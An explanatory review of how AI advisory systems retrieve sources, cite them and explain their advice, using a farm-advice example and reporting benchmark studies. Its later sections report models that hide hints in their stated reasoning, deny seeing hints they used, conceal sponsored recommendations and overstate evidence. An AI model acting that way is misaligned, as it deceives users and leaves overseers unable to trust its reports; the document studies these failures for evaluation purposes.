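Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, measured the search step by itself, using farm advice in Bengali. They collected 284 official Bangladeshi publications from 1999 to 2024 and converted them to text. A language model rewrote the text as 2,882 knowledge units, each covering one topic in about 1,180 characters. A typical unit summarises how to treat wilt disease in chickpeas, including the chemical, the dose and the resistant varieties.

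A separate script, not the model that wrote the units, added the citations. It copied the publisher, document and page numbers from markers in the converted text, so the model could not invent them. However, the script would also copy any errors in the record. The sample unit that Reza and colleagues print gives "BARI" as its publisher, but BARI is not among the five organisations they list as sources, so either the list or the record seems to be wrong.

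They checked the units in two stages. A second language model compared every unit with its source text and scored it from 0 to 5 on four criteria, including whether each claim came from the source. The 283 units that scored 3 or less on any criterion went back to the first model, which rewrote them until they passed. Three agricultural experts then examined 200 units for incorrect terms and for missing details such as doses and waiting periods. They found that 12 (6%) needed correction. If that rate holds for the 2,682 units they didn't examine, about 160 of those have similar faults. An answer written from such a unit could cite the right page and still leave out the waiting period.

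The benchmark has 1,000 queries in three groups. The 400 farmers' questions come from *KrishokChat*, which collected them from interviews with smallholders, Facebook groups and a question-and-answer website. Another 400 come from facts extracted from the publications, such as which disease affects which crop. The last 200 concern safety, including pesticide doses and unapproved uses of chemicals. Three annotators each chose the unit they thought was correct for each farmer's question. For 100 of these questions, no two annotators agreed, so the researchers scored the search methods on the other 900 queries. A method succeeded if the correct unit was among its first ten results.

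| Search method | Farmers' questions (300) | Safety queries (200) | Queries from extracted facts (400) | All 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval (Gemini) | 9.3% | 97.0% | 48.9% | 46.4% |
| Word search (BM25) | 52.3% | 53.9% | 47.8% | 50.6% |

Merging the two lists raised the overall rate to 53.9%. Dense retrieval failed on nine out of ten questions in farmers' own words, even though the two methods had similar averages.

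Its 97% on safety is less reassuring than it looks, because the safety queries are formally worded and use the same product codes and variety names as the publications. Finding the right unit is therefore close to looking up a name. A farmer is more likely to ask, "I sprayed the tomatoes yesterday, can my children eat them?" The benchmark doesn't report results for safety questions worded like that, but judging by the 9.3%, dense retrieval would probably often miss the answer.

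Reza and colleagues blame the difference on vocabulary. A farmer writes that her chickpea leaves are turning yellow and drooping, while the unit she needs is about "wilt disease". In the correct units, 92% of the names of crops, diseases and chemicals did not appear at all in the farmers' questions. This explains why the questions are hard, but not why word search did so much better on them, since word search depends even more on shared vocabulary. Their version of BM25 also matched pairs of letters, which may have helped it find related forms of a word, but they did not test this.

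The results may be specific to this setup. With English questions and Bengali documents, word search fell to 0.4%, while dense retrieval still reached 42.5%. One wrong setting in the Gemini software cut dense retrieval on the Bengali queries from 46.4% to 6.3%. The scoring is also strict, giving no credit for finding a different unit that contained the answer. Still, anyone who runs an advisory system can repeat the basic test by collecting a few hundred real questions from its users and counting how often the search finds the right passage.

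### From publications to recommendations

Advice often combines several sources, and a list of references at the end doesn't show which source supports which part. SCEPTER, a system that Bâra and Oprea (2026) present in *Too much evidence, too little time*, adds an intermediate step. It takes a description of a patient, proposes three hypotheses about the case, and searches PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on each. A language model extracts individual claims from the papers' abstracts, and every claim keeps the identifying number of its paper. The system then writes up to five recommendations under the rule

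recommendation ← claim ← publication

which means that each recommendation must trace to at least one claim and each claim to at least one publication. SCEPTER drops any recommendation that lacks such a chain.

SCEPTER also grades the evidence. A recommendation counts as "strong" only if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support it, and as "weak" if it rests mainly on case reports or expert opinion. In one test case, an anxious student who slept badly had gone from one cup of coffee a day to five. SCEPTER's question-and-answer module retrieved papers linking heavy coffee drinking to anxiety and poor sleep, with a note that they were observational studies and could not establish that coffee was the cause. A doctor could still reasonably suggest cutting down, since that carries little risk, and would know that the causal link is unproven.

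Bâra and Oprea tested the system on 150 cases from a university counselling service. On average, it reduced 576 papers to 53, then to 7 selected claims and 3 recommendations. Five psychologists rated the evidence behind the recommendations 4.9 out of 5 on average. These ratings are opinions about the output, and nobody measured whether students did better. The claims also come from abstracts, which can omit limitations described in the full paper.

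The tomato example shows a gap in the rule. "Spray today at 2 g per litre and wait 7 days" includes a dose, a waiting period, a diagnosis and a judgement about timing. A system that requires only one supporting claim could accept the whole sentence because the label supports the dose. A stricter system would apply the rule to each part, linking the dose and the waiting period to the label, the diagnosis to the disease guide and the grower's report, and "today" to a weather forecast. Each link would still record only that the system associated a claim with a source, so someone would have to read the source to know whether it supports the claim.

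### Old, withdrawn and conflicting documents

Search by similarity does not distinguish current documents from outdated ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to any question about the limit. The same is true of the grower's old label (3 g and 3 days) and the new one (2 g and 7 days). *VersionRAG* (2025) shows the problem in software manuals, where a question about one version of a program brought up passages from three. Its proposed system records how versions of a document relate and directs each question to the right version. On a test of such questions, it answered 90% correctly, against 58% for ordinary RAG.

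For pesticide labels, operators may need only a simpler precaution, which is to record each label's country, registration number and dates, and have the program exclude expired and foreign labels before it searches. Keeping those records current takes most of the effort. The Bengali benchmark includes publications dating back to 1999, and Reza and colleagues warn that it tests only whether a search finds the right document, not whether the document's advice is still valid. Operators should still archive old labels, because anyone investigating past advice will need them.

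Sometimes a publisher withdraws a document altogether. Journals retract papers because of fraud or serious error, and regulators cancel approvals for pesticides. Language models are bad at recognizing when this has happened. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. They rarely made the opposite mistake, with 28 false alarms in a test on 34,070 sound articles, but a model that nearly always answers "not retracted" would do well on that test even if it couldn't tell retracted articles from sound ones.

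*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for systems that cite research:

R = 1 − r / max(1, c)

Here c is the number of citations that support claims, and r is how many of those cite retracted work without a warning. An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, scores 0.95 even if the retracted paper is the only source for the dose. A more useful safeguard is a program that looks up every cited document in a current register of retractions or approvals before the answer reaches the user.

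Valid documents can also disagree. Suppose a leaflet from the local advisory service gives a waiting period of 5 days and the current label gives 7. A language model that receives both might give either figure, or write "5 to 7 days", which neither source supports. The operators can prevent this with a rule that the current label takes precedence on doses and waiting periods. The answer can also mention the disagreement so that a grower who has read the leaflet isn't confused.

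Research findings seldom have such a clear order of authority, so SCEPTER reports disagreements to the doctor. It flags two claims as contradictory if they are about the same topic and point in opposite directions, such as when one study finds that a treatment reduces anxiety and another finds no effect. The psychologists rated this feature 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness. But the number of contradictions SCEPTER finds depends heavily on its settings. In the case of the student who drank coffee, it found one contradiction with a loose filter for relevant papers and eight with a strict one. Seeing only one contradiction therefore doesn't mean that the research mostly agrees.

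### When the system has no source

A search that returns the ten best passages will return ten even if none of them is useful. If the collection has no label for the grower's fungicide, the search may return labels for similar products, and the model may well write a confident answer from them. Some systems therefore assess the passages before answering. *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) describes one that searches again when the evidence is insufficient.

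If the second search fails too, the system should state that it has no source. For a dose, it should do so whenever no current passage covers the same product, crop and country. It should not substitute a potato dose for a tomato dose, or use a figure from the model's training. It can still help by explaining what it searched for and telling the grower where to look on the packet. If the grower hasn't named her product, asking for it is better than refusing to answer. *KrishokChat* includes thousands of test items in which the correct response is to ask for the single most useful missing fact.

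The message "I found no restriction on picking after spraying" could lead a grower to believe that no restriction exists. A failed search is weak evidence that a document doesn't exist. In the Bengali benchmark, the correct unit was always in the collection, but dense retrieval missed it for nine out of ten farmers' questions. The system should therefore add that a restriction may exist and that the grower should read the label before picking.

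### How errors accumulate

Each step in RAG can work well most of the time while the whole system fails fairly often. Take three invented rates. The collection contains the right document in its current version for 95% of questions, the search finds the right passage for 90%, and the model reports the passage correctly for 95%. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the proportion of questions for which all three work is

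0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81

If failures at different steps are independent, nearly one answer in five goes wrong somewhere, even though no single step fails more than one time in ten. In practice, the failures may not be independent. If they all fall on the same difficult questions, 90% of answers pass every step, which is the success rate of the weakest step. If no question has more than one failure, 80% of answers pass every step.

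The calculation also shows which improvements would help most. A model that never misreported a passage would raise the 81% to about 86%, while a perfect search would raise it to 90%. If the invented 90% for search is replaced with the benchmark's 52.3% for word search on farmers' questions, the result drops to 47%, and even a perfect model would raise it only to 50%. A developer in that position should improve the search before paying for a better language model.

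The grower's case has one more step, because the dose on the label is useful to her only if the patches are late blight. If the system's diagnosis is right 80% of the time, independently of the other steps, the figure falls from 81% to 65%. Better documents about fungicides would not improve the diagnosis, but a photograph of the leaves or a visit from an agronomist might.

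## Testing whether a citation supports the advice and was used

Suppose the advisory system tells the tomato grower to wait 7 days before picking and cites a fungicide label. She could ask whether the label exists, whether it is reliable, whether it supports the 7-day wait, and whether it influenced the answer. A citation can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The superseded label exists and supports a 3-day wait, but it isn't reliable. The current label may support the answer without having influenced it.

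Most tests of citations measure whether a source supports the claim, without checking that the source exists. Rao and colleagues point out that these tests overestimate how reliable citations are, because models invent some of the web addresses they cite.

### Scoring support

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a set of test questions with automatic scoring that includes two measures of citation quality.

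*Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, establish it, and 0 otherwise.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant. ALCE treats a citation as irrelevant if its passage cannot support the statement alone and the statement's other citations together can. A citation also scores 0 if its statement has a recall of 0.

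Here is an invented answer to the grower with four statements and five citations.

| Statement | Citations | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Late blight spreads quickly in wet weather | Disease guide | Yes |
| Spray at 2 g per litre | Label; article on tomato varieties | Yes |
| Wait 7 days before picking | Label; manufacturer's web page | Yes |
| Spray today because rain is due tomorrow | None | No |

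Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. The article on varieties counts as irrelevant because it doesn't give the dose and the label does. The other four citations count as relevant, so precision is 80%. The grower doesn't need both the manufacturer's page and the label, but the page still counts as relevant in ALCE because it supports the 7-day wait by itself. Gao and colleagues allowed this because writers often cite extra sources for critical claims, such as medical advice. If the system had cited a weather page for the last statement and that page didn't mention rain, recall would still be 75%, but precision would fall to 4/6, or 67%.

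Both measures give every statement equal weight, so an answer can score 75% whether the unsupported statement is the dose or an incidental remark. They also ignore the reliability of the source, so a system that accurately repeats a superseded label gets a perfect score. A system that copies the top search result and cites it also gets a perfect or nearly perfect score, which is why ALCE scores correctness and fluency separately.

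### Automatic judges and their errors

Checking thousands of citations by hand is expensive, so ALCE uses an entailment model. The model learns to judge whether one text establishes another from many pairs that people have labelled yes or no. When Gao and colleagues compared it with human annotators, it agreed with them on 85.1% of judgements about recall and 77.6% of those about precision.

Partial support is one source of error. Suppose the statement "spray at 2 g per litre and wait 7 days" cites the label and a web page that gives only the dose. A person might give the web page partial credit, but the model can only output yes or no, so ALCE marks the page as irrelevant. Precision can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), one set of GPT-3.5 answers scored 39.5% under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under a revised one.

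Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. On one of ALCE's datasets, the recall of ChatGPT's answers was 74.7% when judged by human annotators and 75.3% when judged by the entailment model. An automatic judge can therefore be reliable enough to compare two systems but too unreliable to check a single sentence that a grower is about to act on.

The agreement also weakens when developers use the judge to select answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. The judge's score rose by 8.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4.6, because selection had favoured both better answers and answers that the judge wrongly approved.

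### Audits of assistants and research agents

Newer audits mostly use a language model as the judge and check answers against live web pages. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 prompts directly to models from the same companies. They split the answers into claims and looked for support for each. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judges on 93% of a sample.

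Amani and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of citations had invented web addresses, but the citation placed directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. A citation elsewhere in the answer supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only from a page that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. The study found no support for another 15% to 20% or more.

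A missing citation is less worrying if one of the search results supports the claim. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy when the adjacent citation supported them, 3.33 when only an uncited search result did, and 2.84 when they had no support. A user who can't find a claim on the cited page may therefore be reading a true statement with the wrong reference, but can't easily tell.

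The study provides less evidence about reliability because it measures popularity, which is a poor proxy. The assistants tended to cite sites that rank high on Tranco, a list of popular websites, and Amani and colleagues interpret this as a preference for authoritative sources. Reddit and YouTube were among the sites that ChatGPT's and Grok's searches returned most often, while a national pesticide register would probably rank far below them on Tranco.

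*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models as research agents and found a similar problem. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. The pages supported the facts they were cited for less often: 77% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 39% for GPT-5 Mini.

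When Onweller and colleagues let agents search more by raising the limit on their actions from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The scores for working links and relevant topics stayed above 92%, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not notice the decline. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

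These scores may be somewhat harsh because the scoring program assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover. Companies have also released newer models since. Citation accuracy was between 78% and 94% in an earlier benchmark that Rao and colleagues describe, and the gap between those scores and these suggests that results depend heavily on the questions and scoring rules.

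AI systems can cite real publications that aren't even on the right topic. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the real publications cited by the research agent InternAgent-1.5 came from unrelated fields. That figure comes from the developers of a competing system and is based on only twenty outputs, so it needs independent confirmation.

### Claims stronger than their sources

A yes-or-no test of support can miss exaggeration. If one trial found that a spray worked in a dry region, a report might cite the trial as evidence that the spray "prevents blight". Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). They measured it in October 2026 in seven research systems, including several current models.

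For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for exceptions and contrary findings. A language model then compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scored it for exaggeration from 1 (none) to 5. According to one report, a method for training models on data from separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data. But in the cited research, performance still got worse as those differences grew.

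Singha Roy and colleagues regard conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, the share of such conclusions was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These percentages are more useful for comparing systems than for counting misleading claims, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more in a sample of 73 claims.

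One likely cause is that the systems rarely open the pages they cite. On 65 research questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which may leave out exceptions further down the page. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

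### Correct citations and faithful ones

Comparing an answer with its sources can't establish where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a *correct* citation, whose document supports the statement, from a *faithful* one. By its definition, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

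In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks for the capital of Germany and the system answers "Berlin". One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took its answer from the document about the capital, citing that document is faithful. But the model may have produced "Berlin" from its training and then matched a document to it, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. A post-rationalised citation is correct if it points to the document about the capital and wrong if it points to the one about nightlife. When it is correct, the reader sees the same text as with a faithful citation.

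Some systems post-rationalise by design. The model writes its answer first, and a program then looks for matching passages. Gao and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on factual questions and got a citation recall of 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model read the passages before answering. The answers were nearly as accurate, but they didn't correspond closely to any passage in the collection.

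When a model writes the answer and the citations together, post-rationalisation is harder to detect. Wallat and colleagues reason that if the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant material to the documents should not change the citation. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for RAG. They copied a short phrase from the model's answer into a different document and asked the question again. The model then cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had earlier rated it relevant but had not cited it.

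### Moving a citation with four words

Those percentages lack a control, so they may include altered documents that the model would have cited anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model received five passages per question and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation.

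Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited. They ran the model again and checked whether the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon that never mentioned him. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead of the article about Ledger, which was still available.

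They measured the effect of the planted words as

effect = P(cites the passage, words planted) − P(cites the passage, nothing planted)

For the main test, the second term is zero. Without the planted words, the model's input is identical to the original, and Khan and Bhuyan had set the model to give the same output for the same input. It therefore produces the original sentence, which did not cite that passage.

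Another version of the test shows why the control matters. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the answer. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, the model cited the passage in all 69 cases when nothing was planted and in 58 (84%) when words were planted. The 84% is therefore not strong evidence of post-rationalisation.

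The table gives the results of the main test for the original model and for three search agents that other researchers trained from it.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

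For the original model, about one citation in seven moved on Natural Questions and HAGRID. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which uses ordinary web pages instead of Wikipedia and gets longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan could not determine which of these differences mattered, but because the rate varies so much between datasets, a single percentage can't describe a model in general.

The three agents had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers and not at all for citing the right passage. None of them was clearly better than the original model, and R-Search was 3 points worse on RAGTruth, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 7 percentage points or more. Khan and Bhuyan would probably have noticed if training had cut the rate on Natural Questions from 14% to 7%,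 but they could easily have missed a fall to 11%.

They suggest penalizing the model during training whenever a citation follows the planted words. This might help, but the model could learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage without becoming more likely to cite what it used.

That possibility reflects a broader limit of the test, which measures sensitivity to wording more directly than the origin of an answer. When the citation moves, the model may still have taken the answer from the original passage and cited the wrong one. It may even have been following its instruction to cite the passages, since the altered one does contain the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that they did not check their cases by hand for this. When the citation doesn't move, the model may have answered from its training and matched the answer to a suitable passage more carefully. The true rate of post-rationalisation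 could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

The results also come from small models that received a fixed set of passages. The three agents normally run their own searches and might cite differently when they do. Larger models may behave differently too, though the 57% for Command R+ is no reason to assume that size solves the problem. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 14%, because Wallat and colleagues used a different citation format and counted only cases where the copied phrase reappeared in the new answer.

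### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the process inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how the model's preference changed between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence with a full stop. The score is

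(patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the strength of the preference for a bracket in that run. Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying some values into the irrelevant run raises it to 1, those values account for (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the difference.

No single part of the model controlled citation. Disrupting one important component could remove more than 60% of the effect, but restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Citation seemed to depend heavily on matching names. The word "Uganda" in the question was the same in both runs, yet swapping the internal values at that word could restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that these values record whether the document had already mentioned Uganda.

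By contrast, the values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. This suggests that the process that determines whether the model cites a source may be partly separate from the one that produces the answer. That would fit the planting results, in which a few matching words were enough to produce a citation. The risk for the grower would be a citation to a page that mentions tomatoes and late blight but doesn't contain the advice.

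The evidence for a separate process is indirect, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers. They studied one model with 8 billion parameters, mostly on one-fact questions with one document. On such questions, they recovered over 90% of missing citations by strengthening the components they had found. On harder questions that needed several documents, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

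### When influence matters

As with other kinds of reasons, faithfulness matters little to a grower who is checking one claim against the current label. Wallat and colleagues argue that it matters more in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and support is hard to judge. But a model can misread a document that influenced it, so showing that influence would not establish that a difficult legal claim is right, and the user would still need someone who can judge the document.

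When the evidence is mixed, a model that starts with an answer and then looks for a source may cite the one trial that supports that answer and ignore three that don't. A user who opens only the cited trial would find nothing wrong, because it does support the claim.

Whether a cited source influenced the advice matters more to people who need to predict how a system will behave. Suppose its operators test it on 200 fungicides that have been on sale for years, and it gets every dose right with a correct citation. If the system took the doses from the labels, it should also do well on a product registered last month. If it took them from its training, the test is a poor guide to how it will do on the new product, which was not in the training text.

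Unfaithful citations also make faults harder to repair. Suppose the manufacturer lowers a dose from 3 g to 2 g and the operators load the new label, but the system keeps recommending 3 g and citing the label. If the operators assume the answer came from the label, they may waste time looking for a scanning error when the figure came from the model's training.

They can check by changing the dose in a test copy of the label to an unusual figure, such as 2.7 g, and asking again. Wallat and colleagues list a similar condition for faithfulness, that altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer or the evidence behind it, but their experiment did not test this. If the system still answers 3 g and cites the altered label, the citation is unfaithful. If it answers 2.7 g, the label influenced the dose, though the advice to spray today may have come from somewhere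 else.

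## The reasons a language model gives for its own advice

A grower who doubts a recommendation can ask the system to explain it. If the system has recommended BlightStop (an invented fungicide) over several others, it will readily give reasons. Even if those reasons are good, they may not describe how the model arrived at BlightStop.

Many current models write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The working becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can shape the advice. But the model produces each word through a very large calculation that never appears as text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe that calculation as highly distributed and argue that turning it into a step-by-step narrative necessarily loses information.

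The grower often sees only a summary of the model's working, or a few sentences of reasons in the answer. A summary can omit the one sentence that mattered, and any fault in the working carries over into it.

If she asks later why the system chose BlightStop, the model generates a new explanation rather than retrieving a record of the earlier calculation. It uses the conversation so far, which may not include the original working, and generates a plausible explanation the same way it generates a plausible dose.

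Researchers often overlook that a model's chain of thought may not show how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did so.

### Adding a hint

The standard test resembles the planted words that Khan and Bhuyan used on citations. Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer. They then add a hint to the prompt (the text the model receives) that favours a different answer, and ask again. If the model switches to the favoured answer, they look for the hint in its stated reasons. The result is a disclosure rate:

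disclosure rate = (switched answers whose reasons mention the hint) / (all switched answers)

In an invented version for the tomato grower, the system's operator has a deal with the maker of BlightStop and adds a line to the instructions that users don't see: "BlightStop is a partner product. Favour it where suitable." A tester puts 200 growers' questions to the system without that line, then with it. In 40 cases the recommendation switches from another product to BlightStop. The system mentions the partnership in its stated reasons in 10 of those 40 cases, a disclosure rate of 25%.

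In the other 30 cases, the system's stated reason might be that BlightStop withstands rain. This may be true, but it can't explain the switch, because BlightStop withstood rain equally well in the first run, when the system recommended something else.

Some switches may happen by chance, so this test needs a control, as the planted words did. Suppose the tester repeats the first run, still without the partner line, and 8 recommendations switch to BlightStop. Then about 8 of the 40 switches probably had nothing to do with the partnership, and the rate is closer to 10 out of 32, or 31%.

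### What models disclose

In the best-known early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased models with features such as example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer credited to an authority. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them. Even *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, an essay arguing that critics have made too much of such findings, accepts that the experiment rules out the simplest picture, in which the model reasons from the question and its answer depends only on that reasoning.

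In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models with multiple-choice questions. They used six types of hint:

- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model had chosen this answer before
- a visual pattern
- an answer in the question's metadata
- a look at how the grading worked
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length isn't a reliable sign of openness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

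These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often than earlier models without reasoning training.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and versions of the same six hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The average disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied considerably with the type of hint but little with the size of the model.

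| Hint | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a key without permission | 79.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to advice, because users often supply such hints. If the grower writes that her neighbour, who has grown tomatoes for forty years, thinks it's late blight, the system may agree because of the neighbour's opinion but cite the brown patches as its reason, and she would mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

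Young's higher average is weak evidence that models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues and 74.8% in Young's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was less strict about what counted as mentioning a hint, and that the company may have updated the model. The choice of scoring method alone can change the figures a lot. For the professor's opinion, a second method that accepted certain key phrases gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%.

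By a rough count of keywords, the models mentioned the hint in their working about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but the models may have left the hint out simply because he asked them to choose one of four options, which doesn't call for much explanation. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn that the hint influenced it.

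### Sponsors in the prompt

The BlightStop example is invented, but its business model is real. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The operator's instructions encouraged but did not require each model to favour certain airlines. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. The models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

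In another experiment, the user had already asked for a different airline, and the models could still bring up the sponsored one. Claude 4.5 Opus failed 98% of the time to disclose that its recommendation was sponsored, and GPT-5.1 failed 89% of the time. Yet in the first experiment Claude 4.5 Opus had recommended the expensive flight only 28% of the time, much less often than most models, so a model that recommends sponsored options relatively rarely may still fail to disclose the sponsorship when it does.

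Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten newer open models and two older ones from OpenAI. When these models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly in about 70% of cases. The researchers at first measured only 3%, because their automatic judge was reading the models' working as well as their answers, and the working contained the words "Sponsoring Partners", copied from the operator's instructions. An auditor with access to the working would have found the sponsorship easily, but the customer would not have seen it.

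People rarely notice such influence unaided. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one. With a chatbot that merely listed them first, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% picked a sponsored book, and fewer than a quarter of that group reported noticing any bias. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share picking a sponsored book only to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The stakes were low, since most participants later preferred a dollar to their book. A grower spending real money on a fungicide may well be more careful.

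*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) explains that familiar advertising rules fit this situation badly because they were written for advertisements people can see, and here the sponsor can influence the wording of the advice itself. It proposes that users should be able to distinguish sponsored influence from the system's other output. The disclosure rates above suggest that operators shouldn't leave disclosure to the model. An operator knows whether a sponsor's line is in the prompt, so an ordinary program can print a notice whenever it is. The notice would be accurate, though the book experiment suggests it may not change many decisions.

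### When the model has to write it down

Critics of the hint test argue that it uses the wrong kind of task. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything down. On harder problems, it needs to write out intermediate steps to reach an answer, so the important ones should appear in its written reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It first repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result within the margin of error. It then gave three models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues that ranged from the answer itself to difficult puzzles that led to it. Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found three in which that reasoning was plausibly unfaithful.

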